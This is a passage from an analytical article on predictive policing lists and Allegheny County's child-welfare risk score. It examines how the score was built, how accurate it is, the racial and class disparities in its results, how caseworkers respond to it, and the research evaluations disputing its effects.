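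The people on the active list were 53 percent Latino, 31 percent Black and 15 percent white. Those arrested for serious violent crime in the city were 49 percent Latino, 34 percent Black and 12 percent white. The list therefore added little racial disparity to that already present in arrests, but the comparison cannot show whether the arrests were fair.

LASER could have created a feedback loop, since a police contact could add a point to a person's score and the list encouraged more contact. Staff told the auditors that only contacts involving a gun counted, which would have limited the loop, but no written rule required this. In practice, officers seldom met the people on the list. They could not find the person in about 70 percent of attempted parole checks and similar visits.

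Other lists led to far more contact. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people the sheriff's office expected to commit crimes, according to a Tampa Bay Times investigation cited by The Markup. At least one in ten people on the list were under 18.

The Chicago inspector general found that the police department did not update its scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The model also counted arrests that had ended without charges or in acquittal, so a mistaken arrest could raise a person's score. Few officers understood what the score meant. One district commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data showed that 16.3 percent were confirmed members. According to a Chicago Sun-Times analysis that The Markup cites, 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men. That figure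 is not adjusted for the risk of being shot, which is also very uneven in the city, so it cannot show how much of the disparity reflects bias and how much reflects need.

### The end of these tools and what followed

Chicago shut down its risk models on 1 November 2019, just after the federal grant for them ran out. The models had gone years without a proper test. The research organisation RAND evaluated the first version, but the police were using the fifth by the time its report came out. The LAPD stopped entering data on Chronic Offenders in August 2018 and later said it would stop tracking people it considered most likely to commit crimes, as Courthouse News reported.

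Police use of PredPol declined more gradually. The PredPol predictions in The Markup's data end in April 2020 for Los Angeles and before 2021 for 20 of the 38 places, which suggests that more than half had stopped using it. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The tools therefore look less entrenched than Eubanks feared when she wrote that digital systems are remarkably hard to decommission.

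The LAPD continued data-driven policing, however. Its later programme, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, combines data mining and surveillance with the language of community policing, according to a critical report summarised by Community Resource Hub. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, still includes the police among the users of automated decision systems. It does not name a police product, so it is not evidence that person-based scores like Chicago's have returned.

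For people in welfare databases, cooperation between agencies may now matter more than crime forecasts. In spring 2026 Community Resource Hub listed new research on the revival of 287(g) agreements, under which local police formally work with federal immigration authorities. Providers in Los Angeles may not disclose a homeless person's immigration status in response to a spoken request, but a name and address could be enough to find that person.

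*Harnessing AI* (Sipili, 2024) reports that civic leaders in some cities are turning to artificial intelligence to detect homeless encampments, with the stated aim of helping to provide services. Many people who work with the homeless fear that cities will also use this information for enforcement.

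## How does Allegheny County score families, and why does Eubanks object?

Allegheny County keeps records from many public agencies in one data warehouse. By 2017 it held more than 640 million records on about a million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). The records covered child welfare, mental health care, drug treatment, public benefits, juvenile justice and time in jail. When someone reported a family, hotline staff could already look up its records in the warehouse. But the search was slow, and two screeners could give the same jail record very different weight.

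In 2014 the county picked a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California, to turn these records into a score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the work cost about $1.2 million, including two outside evaluations.

The county argued that staff had been deciding badly without a score. When the researchers scored old reports, they found that staff had investigated 48 percent of the lowest-scoring ones, but only 1 percent of those investigations led to a foster placement within two years. Staff had also closed about a quarter of the highest-scoring reports. This comparison is partly circular because the model's own scores define which reports were risky.

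### From a hotline call to a decision

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation within 24 hours if a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the county doesn't use the AFST for those decisions. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, which it calls general protective services reports. These made up about three-quarters of the 15,768 reports it received in 2017.

Suppose a teacher reports that a pupil often arrives hungry and unwashed. The screener writes down the allegation and lists the child, any siblings, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults in the home. The screener then checks their names against the warehouse, personally rates the danger, and clicks a button to run the AFST. The software retrieves the history of everyone on the list. It uses this history, not the teacher's allegation, to estimate a probability for each child, which it converts into a score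 from 1 to 20.

Each point on the scale covers 5 percent of the children in the developers' test data. A 20 therefore means that a child's estimated risk is in the top 5 percent, not that removal is nearly certain. A household with several children gets the highest of their scores.

In an April 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes what the screener sees. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol", and the default is to close the report. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and there is no default. A supervisor makes the final decision and can override either default. Neither the investigator nor the courts ever see the score.

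Some households get no score. In April 2017, about 10 percent of reports went unscored because the warehouse held only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone involved.

In interviews cited by the county's review, screeners could not say which facts the model used to calculate the score or how much each one counted. Some had rerun the model with slightly different information to see what changed. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

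### How the developers built the model

The developers started with 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, as they explain in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Each record described one child in one report, so a report about three children produced three records. For each record, they gathered more than 800 facts as they stood on the day of the call, such as whether a parent had ever been in the county jail. They then checked what happened to the child over the next two years.

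The first version used a procedure called regression to set the weights. In simplified form:

probability = F(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … )

Each x is a fact about the household and each w is its weight. F converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A positive weight raises the estimated risk and a negative one lowers it.

To choose the facts, the developers first dropped those with a weak statistical link to the outcome. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples and kept the facts that remained linked to the outcome, which left 112. They describe their cut-offs as "rather arbitrary". Of the 71 facts in the model that predicted foster placement, 16 recorded food stamps, cash aid or disability benefits (SSI), and two recorded the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood.

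The county left race out of the score because including it barely improved accuracy. The developers warned that other facts, such as criminal justice history, were closely linked to race and could reintroduce it indirectly.

### What the score predicts

The developers needed a proxy outcome for maltreatment. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, because only 21 children in the data had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a report. The developers therefore predicted two events that the county did record: a new report and a placement in foster care. Later versions predicted only removal from the home.

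| Version | In use | Event predicted within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | A new report, if staff closed the current one; foster placement, if they investigated it |
| 2 | From December 2018 | Removal from the home |
| 2.1 | In July 2021 | Removal from the home, with updated weights |
| 3 | By early 2023 | Removal from the home |

The label "2.1" comes from *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an analysis by the civil rights organisation the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the statisticians at HRDAG.

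The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score on its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". On an earlier version of the page, it wrote instead about the chance that a child would need to be removed from the home. These outcomes differ because a child can suffer harm that no agency discovers, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

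The county appears to have changed the wording but not the model. The current page mentions no new version or outcome, and the methodology report it cites dates from 2019. In its 2024 review, the county still said the model predicted whether a judge would order a child's removal within two years. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper about spotting potential harms before a system is built, also says the model predicts foster placement. A more recent change is possible, but the county would need some record of harm to train the model on, and it does not name one.

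### How accurate is the score?

The developers mainly measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This measure, similar to the one used for the county's housing score, is the chance that the model ranks a child who later entered foster care above one who did not. A coin toss would score 50 percent and a perfect model 100 percent.

The developers first reported an AUC of 76 percent for the placement model. The county later corrected this to 70 percent because the way the developers split their data between building and testing the model had inflated the result. The ACLU calculated an AUC of 73.9 percent for version 2.1.

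The table below gives the results for each risk group, because an AUC does not show how many high-scoring families will lose a child. The first two columns of figures come from the developers' data from before the launch, and the last from the county's records for the years when version 1 was in use.

| Category under version 1 | Share of records | Foster placement within two years | Reports investigated, 2016–2018 |
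|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 31% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 42% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 47% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" | 24% | 22.3% | 61% |

Out of 1,000 records, about 240 would have been in the top category. In about 54 of those, the child entered foster care within two years. About 43 more placements came from the other categories. The model performed far better than chance, but most of the families it put in the top category did not have a child placed in foster care in that time. Its results on new reports may be worse, since these records include the ones used to build it.

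Help from the county may have kept some of the 186 children at home, and some of the 54 removals may have been unnecessary, so these numbers don't give an exact count of mistakes.

The developers set the top category's threshold to capture as many as possible of the families in which maltreatment had killed or nearly killed a child. It captured 49 percent of them. But this is little evidence that the model could help prevent such cases. Of the reports it could score, only 18 came more than 50 days before the incident. In many other cases, the county first heard of the child during or after the incident.

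### Does the model predict harm or the agency's decisions?

Eubanks's most basic objection in *Automating Inequality* is that the model predicts what callers, caseworkers and judges will do, not which children will suffer harm. In version 1 of the model, a neighbour with a grudge could make a prediction come true by calling again. A critic's letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) describes how this could happen with less malice, since a family reported because it is poor is likely to be reported again if it is still poor a year later. The letter quotes Eubanks's complaint that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting".

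The county has in effect accepted this objection to predicting new reports. It stopped doing so in late 2018 and later explained that a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

The county still defends the use of foster placement. A judge decides on placements, and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers, so the county considers the outcome "reasonably independent" of its child welfare staff. This is only partly convincing, because judges see only the cases that the agency brings to them. In the developers' data, 13 percent of children whose reports staff investigated entered foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those whose reports staff closed. The figures cannot show how much of this difference arose because staff picked out the children in more danger and how much because the investigations themselves made removal more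 likely.

The best evidence against Eubanks's objection comes from hospital records, which child welfare staff do not create. The developers matched children's scores with visits to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The hospital had treated 3.14 percent of children whose highest score was 20 for a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. The gap was much smaller for accidental falls, which are less likely to involve maltreatment, at 5.25 percent compared with 3.79 percent.

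However, the developers used the highest score a child ever received, even if it came after the injury, so an assault could have led to a report and then a high score. Another of their comparisons avoids this problem by using only scores from the two years before a hospital visit. In that comparison, children treated for assault had an average score of about 15, and those treated for falls averaged 12. So the score gives some information about danger to children, but it is a much weaker guide than it appears in the first comparison.

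### Two families with the same difficulty

Eubanks's point that public services leave records with the state, and private ones do not, is also an objection to the AFST. Even a perfect record of removals would not solve this problem, because the problem is in the model's inputs, not the outcome it predicts.

Two hypothetical mothers are recovering from the same opioid addiction, and each has a seven-year-old son. A neighbour reports each mother for leaving her son alone. The first mother gets treatment through Medicaid, and a record of it goes into the county's data warehouse. The second has insurance through her job and sees a private doctor, who sends the county no records. The model's other data on the two families is identical.

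Suppose the second family scores 15. The ACLU found similar real cases in which people's records differed only in whether the database showed a mental health or addiction history for the alleged perpetrator. Those with such a history scored 0 to 3 points higher, so the first family would score between 15 and 18. If it scored 18, the county would investigate by default, whereas the second family's report has no default.

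If the addiction puts the boys in danger, the missing record can make the model underestimate the danger to the second boy. If treatment is making them safer, the first mother still has a higher score because she sought help through a public programme.

The county is right that the gap existed before the AFST, since a screener could already find the first mother's treatment record and not the second's. But a screener can decide that the treatment is a good sign, while the model adds the same weight every time.

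Collecting records from private insurers would treat the two mothers alike, but it would put more families under surveillance. Leaving out mental health and addiction records would also treat them alike. When the ACLU left these records out, the model's AUC fell by less than one percentage point.

### Avoiding help, and carrying a record

Eubanks fears that the AFST will discourage parents from using services that could keep a child safe, because using them leaves a record that the tool can use in scoring the family. But this can deter only parents who know or suspect that their records count, and the ACLU cites reporting that many affected families may not know the tool exists.

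The county's 2024 review describes discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, who felt that predictive models widened surveillance and reinforced the agency's punitive role. These discussions show that the fear exists, but not how many parents have turned down treatment or benefits because of it. They also don't show how much of it is fear of a score rather than the older fear of a caseworker's visit.

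Eubanks's claim that past contact raises later scores has firmer evidence. The county confirms that Version 1 counted earlier reports about a child even if investigators had not substantiated them. The county says it must delete unfounded reports after one year and 120 days, and founded ones after a longer period. But the model also uses facts about whether someone was ever in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits, and these never expire.

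This is one step in Eubanks's feedback loop. Removals could complete the loop in another way, because the next version of the model may be trained on any that follow a high score. The loop is weaker because investigators and judges don't see the score. Reports from the public also slow it, as they do in policing.

### The exchange of early 2018

*Wired* published an excerpt from Eubanks's book on 15 January 2018. On 31 January the county said in an unsigned reply that the piece had "numerous inaccuracies". The county denied that the AFST unfairly targets poor families, and said her statement that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation" was false. Eubanks learned of the reply on 9 February and answered it on her website a week later.

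In her answer, Eubanks (2018) praised the county for giving her access and called its managers well-intentioned. On the targeting of poor families, she quoted what Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data analysis office, had told her: "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton had added that the data could still help protect children. Both sides therefore accepted that the data overrepresented poor families, but they disagreed about whether using it was fair.

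The county had said that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. Eubanks used this figure against the county, concluding that public services raised the score for the other 55 percent. This goes slightly too far, because some families' scores may not have changed, which makes 55 percent an upper limit. The figure also covers benefits such as food stamps and cash aid, not every public service. Benefits could still have raised the score for a majority of families. But the figure also shows that, contrary to what readers of the book might assume, public benefits do not always count against a family.

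Eubanks also cited the county's statement that staff did not investigate 30 percent of the highest-scored cases. She wrote that these cases were "thrown out as baseless" and that this suggested an unacceptable rate of error. But supervisors closed these reports without an investigation, so nobody established that they were baseless. The 30 percent measures how often supervisors disagreed with the tool, and either could have been wrong. The true rate of disagreement was higher, at 39 percent for the two years to November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

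The dispute over "automatically triggers" was partly about what the words mean. Eubanks replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in. This fairly describes a default, and the county had used stronger language itself. The developers had written that screeners "would be required" to accept these reports, though supervisors could override this. The county's earlier web page said allegations at this level "must be investigated". But her phrase also suggests that no human decides, which is wrong because supervisors overrule the tool in more than a third of such cases.

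Eubanks had heard that the county planned to give staff less discretion, and asked for details. Supervisors can still override the tool, and the county says they regularly do. But the county now has a default for low scores as well as high ones.

Finally, Eubanks asked the county to publish the model's weights. The county had released the list of facts in the model, but she said the county and the developers had refused her direct request for the weights. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether a given fact raised or lowered a score. Later, the 2019 edition of the methodology report offered the weights on request, and the county gave the ACLU the weights for several versions.

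The developers warn that even researchers cannot interpret each weight on its own, because many of the facts being weighted overlap. For example, a negative weight on one measure of food stamps may only offset a positive weight on another. But someone with the weights can calculate and compare scores for different families, as the ACLU did.

### The ethical review

The county had commissioned an ethical review before the launch. Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, who studies child welfare at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that using the AFST was ethically appropriate if the county met certain conditions. The county calls their review independent, but according to a methodology report from its Department of Human Services, both were members of the group whose bid won the contract. That makes the review a weak outside check, though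 it does not make their arguments wrong.

Dare and Gambrill's main argument is that it could be wrong not to use the most accurate method of deciding which reports to investigate. The county has to make these decisions with or without a model, and screeners also make mistakes and have prejudices. If a model makes fewer mistakes, fewer families face a needless investigation and fewer children in danger go unnoticed.

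They also thought it mattered that the county would calculate a score only after someone had made a report. The developers had considered scoring every child at birth. Most of those families would have given the county no reason to look at their records. A report provides at least some reason, and waiting for one limits the number of families whose data the county searches.

Dare and Gambrill accepted that the data contain racial disparities, and compared the problem with the feedback loop in predictive policing. They considered the AFST different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family, and help if needed, rather than punishment.

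This is the weakest part of their case. An investigation can correct a misleading score, but it can also end with a court removing a child. The developers acknowledge that investigations may harm families. Whether a parent finds the visit helpful depends on what the county can offer. Dare and Gambrill recognised this, and made adequate funding, effective services, staff training and continued monitoring part of the ethical case.

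In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services welcomed the analysis's conclusion and described three hours of staff training on the tool's limits. It also dismissed concerns about consent and privacy because the county already held the data and screeners could already see it. This answers the question of legal access, but not Eubanks's objection to what follows when the county holds such records on some families and not on others.

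### Design choices as policy

Dare and Gambrill's argument depends on being able to identify the most accurate model. The ACLU's 2023 analysis showed that several quite different models can be almost equally accurate, in which case choosing between them is a policy decision.

The ACLU team used the county's data and weights to rebuild version 2.1 without certain facts. Leaving out juvenile probation lowered the AUC from 73.9 to 73.7 percent, and so did leaving out every fact about whether someone had *ever* been in a particular system. But these facts affect some families much more than others. The table shows the share of reported households with at least one such record. Like the county, the ACLU counted a household as Black if at least one member was recorded as Black.

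| Record of anyone in the household | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation, ever | 27% | 9% |
| County jail, ever | 65% | 40% |
| Eligibility for at least one public benefit programme, ever | 97% | 80% |

Parents cannot remove these marks. The ACLU argues that the county has in effect put parents under permanent suspicion without public debate, for almost no gain in accuracy.

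However, most of the disparity would remain if these facts were dropped. For reports naming five or more people, the version 2.1 model would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the permanent facts, the gap was 15.6 points. These figures are not adjusted for differences in risk.

The ACLU also criticised the use of the highest score in each household. In its example, a family has three children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old, but the teenager's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol. The county has a reason to consider every child, because the label "victim" is often arbitrary when neglect affects the whole home, but it could show the screener all three scores.

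Larger families are more likely to get a high score because a household is assigned the highest score among its children. About 15 percent of individual children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.85³) of including at least one child who scores that high. The true figure is lower because siblings share parents and many records. Under the county's rules, the high-risk protocol would have applied to 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others. The ACLU found that family size did not explain this gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

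The ACLU openly opposes such tools, and it tested a version that the county had already replaced. It believed that several design choices had carried over to version 3, but it could not test that version. It asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none. HRDAG (2023) also lists a follow-up article from December 2023, in which the same team argues that the tool overestimates risk.

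### The Justice Department's inquiry

Federal lawyers also took an interest in the use of health and disability records. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the Justice Department's civil rights division had been looking into whether the AFST could lead to discrimination against disabled people (WESA, *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*). Two unnamed sources said government lawyers had urged them to submit formal complaints. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, had filed one in October 2022 for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

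The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits discrimination based on disability, including many mental health conditions. The AFST has at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, as well as whether someone received SSI. The county answered that these facts helped predict removals, and that disabled parents might also need more support. It said it had updated the model several times and sometimes dropped data related to disability.

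Traci LaLiberte, an expert on disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that a model should not judge parents on characteristics they cannot change. In the ACLU's test of version 2.1, leaving out mental health and addiction records made little difference to accuracy, which also weakens the county's defence, at least for that version.

The Justice Department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department. The full scope of the inquiry was unclear then, and no finding, lawsuit or settlement appears to have become public since.

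## Have child-welfare scores increased investigations of poor and Black families?

In the ACLU's test, the AFST put a larger share of Black households than of others under the high-risk protocol. That gap is in what the tool recommends, and hotline staff can overrule the scores. Eubanks's claim about race depends on whether the racial gap in their decisions is larger with the tool than without it.

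### The score alone and the score with staff

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh measured both gaps for neglect reports in the AFST's first two years. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, April 2022) reported their finding that the tool marked 32.5 percent of reported Black children for a "mandatory" investigation between August 2016 and May 2018, compared with 20.8 percent of white children. The county did not challenge these numbers, but Erin Dalton, by then the director of its human services department, called the research a "hypothetical scenario" because the county had never let the tool decide by itself.

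The county also objected that the team had used old data, and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran every analysis on it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives their new results for reports that staff were free to investigate or close.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
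|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The AFST alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row is calculated as if the county had investigated every child in the tool's two highest categories. Stapleton and colleagues concluded, correctly, that staff had reduced the tool's disparity by more than 10 points, but that larger disparity was hypothetical. The actual gap hardly changed from before the AFST. The county could therefore cite the study to point out that Black children were no worse off, while Logan Stapleton could tell the Associated Press that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families".

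The hypothetical row also involves more investigations, covering about 59 percent of the Black and white children in the data, while staff investigated about 47 percent. A stricter rule might have produced a smaller gap. But the "mandatory" category alone had a gap of 11.7 points, so the tool's disparity was clearly larger than the disparity in staff decisions.

Other results changed with the new data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent, judged by the events the tool was designed to predict. In the second, staff did slightly better, at 50.4 percent against 48.4. The first analysis also suggested that the investigation rate rose by about 10 percentage points after the launch, but the second showed no real change. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw conclusions about whether the tool or staff are more accurate.

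### How closely staff follow a score

A software fault allowed researchers to test whether staff follow a score blindly. For more than two years the AFST sometimes displayed the wrong score, partly because database queries returned zeros for facts that were on file. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones, using 11,802 reports. A local foundation funded the work and the county collaborated on it. Chouldechova had written an earlier paper on the tool with Vaithianathan.

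Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30 percent of the rest. Staff could still read the full records and hear the caller's account, so they noticed dangers that the displayed score did not reflect.

Staff were less good at disregarding scores that were too high. When the screen showed a "mandatory" label by mistake, they investigated 57 percent of the families, compared with 66 percent of all families with that label. The overall investigation rate was about 45 percent. Many of the mislabelled families probably had correct scores just below the threshold, so the label may not explain all of the difference between 57 and 45 percent.

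The AFST changed which reports staff investigated. Before the launch, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have fallen in the top category, and afterwards 71 percent. The overall investigation rate stayed the same, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency investigating as many reports as it has staff for. Investigating more reports in the top category therefore meant investigating fewer in lower ones. The investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that the tool had neither worsened nor significantly reduced the disparity.

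The staff in this study had learned the job without a score. Cheng, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Cheng found no evidence that this differed by the child's race. But if experienced staff keep leaving, decisions may come to follow the scores more closely, and the disparity in decisions may move closer to the disparity in the scores.

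In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of recorded caseworker discussions and found that workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw the same pattern in the AFST data, where decisions changed most at very high and very low scores. The tool's disparity among top scores therefore matters more than its average disparity, since a gap between a 9 and an 11 may not change any decision.

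### Did the racial gap in Allegheny County change?

The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the AFST twice. They did not build the tool, but the county paid for their work and wrote the public summaries of it.

The first evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the rate of investigations did not rise overall. Among investigated children, Black children had been more likely than white children to have a case opened for services, and this gap narrowed, mainly because the agency opened cases for more white children.

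The AFST's estimated effect on investigations depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. Before the launch, the investigation rate was falling for every racial group, and fastest for Black children. The AFST "largely halted" the decline, most noticeably for Black children. Suppose a group's rate fell steadily from 50 to 44 percent in the 18 months before the launch, then stayed at 44 percent for the next 18 months. That is 3 points below the earlier average of 47 percent, so the tool seems to have lowered the rate. But if the decline would have continued to 38 percent, the average without the tool would have been 41 percent, and the tool raised the rate by 3 points. The county acknowledges that nobody knows whether the decline would have continued.

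The county changed other rules when it launched the score. Staff had to make a preliminary home visit to any household with a child under seven, and the county lowered this age to four. Screeners also began recommending decisions that supervisors had previously made. The evaluation cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the score.

Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarises the second phase, which covered a later version of the model. Investigations rose by 2 percentage points. Children with low scores became less likely to be investigated, while those with high scores became substantially more likely. The gap in investigations between Black and white children shrank by 32 percent, but the county does not mark this as statistically significant. About 12 of the 17 months after the launch of this version fell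 during the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed who reported families and what they saw. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for several characteristics of the children, but adjustment cannot fully correct for the pandemic's effects.

### Black and white families with the same score

The strongest claims in favor of the AFST come from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who built the tool, disclose that they still work with the county and state that nobody commissioned this study.

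Rittenhouse and colleagues used county records from 2010 to 2020 and the same difference-in-differences method as the Indiana study to measure how the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families changed after the launch. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap then fell by 2.0 points, to about 8.9, a reduction of 19 percent. When the researchers compared families with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap started at 5.9 points and fell by 2.7 points, or 46 percent. Among families with the highest scores, 19 and 20, it fell from 10.6 points to 1.8.

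All three results describe the same decisions but measure different things. The raw gap shows how much more often staff investigate Black families than white families. The gap at equal risk shows whether staff treat families with the same score differently. These two gaps can differ greatly. Suppose 60 of 100 Black families and 30 of 100 white families have high scores.

| Share of families investigated | Black, high score | White, high score | Black, low score | White, low score | All Black families | All white families |
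|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 58% | 39% |
| With the tool | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 56% | 38% |

In this example, the tool removes a 10-point gap in how families with equal scores are treated. But the raw gap falls only from 19 points to 18, because more of the Black families have high scores. Someone living in a neighbourhood full of such families would notice almost no change.

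The comparison at equal risk also relies on the score to define equal risk. If the records exaggerate the danger in Black families because police and agencies have watched them more closely, then a Black family and a white family with the same score are not in equal danger, and treating them the same based on their scores would still be unfair. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that disparities at the same score are probably unwarranted if the model predicts equally well for both groups.

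Most of the improvement among high-scoring families came from investigating more white families. Screen-in rates by score suggest that white families had been the least likely of the high scorers to be investigated, and that the AFST raised their rate. This reduces a racial disparity without necessarily sparing any Black family an investigation.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at what happened after staff decided to investigate. They added a second comparison, with abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. The gap in case openings fell by 5.6 points, about nine-tenths of its earlier size, and the gap in removals within three months fell by 3.1 points, about three-quarters. The investigators never saw the scores, so any change must come from a difference in which families reached them.

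The fall in removals has two possible explanations. The AFST may have led staff to families earlier, when help at home could still prevent a removal. Or it may have given high scores to Black families in little danger, whom staff would otherwise have left alone. Investigating more such families would lower the removal rate even if no child was better off. The 2023 paper raises both possibilities but cannot establish which is correct.

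Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) published the journal version in July 2026. It adds an analysis of false positives and false negatives, from which they conclude that the disparity fell while welfare improved for both groups. This addresses the earlier uncertainty, but there is still the problem that agency decisions help create the events counted as correct predictions.

The estimated size of the effect on investigations may also depend on the method used. In 2022 the Associated Press quoted an unpublished analysis by the AFST's developers, supplied by the county, that found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm on this disparity". The later papers did find one, and it is unclear what changed between the analyses.

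### A randomised trial in Colorado

Researchers who compare outcomes before and after a tool is introduced can mistake the effects of a new law or a pandemic for the effect of the tool. Random assignment avoids this because such events affect both groups alike. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial of a model similar to the AFST from November 2020 to March 2022 in a Colorado county, which Allegheny's research review identifies as Larimer. Vaithianathan's research centre built the model and supplied the scores, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial.

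Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see the score for only a randomly chosen half of households, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Staff did not have to consult the score, and it did not set a default decision, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

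Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, so they didn't have to rely on the agency's own decisions. There were about 166 injury-related admissions per 1,000 children without the score and about 132 with it, a reduction of 21 percent (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. Visits with an explicit diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change.

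The number of investigations stayed the same, and staff did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to discuss what had changed. A family with a long history might already have an open case, for instance, so another investigation would add little. The results are evidence that a score can help even if staff do not follow its recommendations.

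The findings on race are much weaker because only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, staff without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, the rates were similar. But some of these groups contained as few as 23 Black children, and a percentage based on 23 children has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, or more if some are siblings. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by 13 points, but this estimate is also imprecise.

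Grimon and Mills also corrected an error in earlier drafts, which had reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The statistical software had mishandled the test, and the corrected reductions, though still large, could be due to chance. Allegheny County's 2023 summary had cited the earlier figures as statistically significant and described "striking alignment" between this trial and the studies of the AFST. The trial's results still point in the same direction as those studies, but they no longer strongly confirm them.

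Low-income children are a larger group in the trial, and the role of staff matters more for them. Grimon and Mills found no sign that staff investigated children on food stamps at a different rate from others. They estimated that low-income and Hispanic children would have faced more investigations if the county had simply investigated the children with the highest scores, instead of having staff use the score as one piece of information. As in the Carnegie Mellon research, the disparity was larger with the tool alone than when staff used it, but this time the disparity was also one of class.

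### Scores used after an investigation has begun

Single counties may be unusual, especially ones that invite researchers in. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied 1,028,074 reports from 121 counties in eight states. These counties used their tools during investigations rather than at the hotline. By then, caseworkers had already visited the family and had to decide whether to confirm the allegation, which can lead to compulsory services or the loss of a child. The study therefore shows what happens to families already under investigation, but cannot show whether scores lead agencies to investigate more families.

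All but five of the counties used a tool called Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback. It estimated the chance of another confirmed finding within 12 months and flagged children above 50 percent. A flag usually prompted the caseworker to review the evidence again and a supervisor to check the file. Eiermann matched children investigated in the year after each county adopted its tool with children from the year before who shared their county, race, sex, type of allegation and history of confirmed maltreatment.

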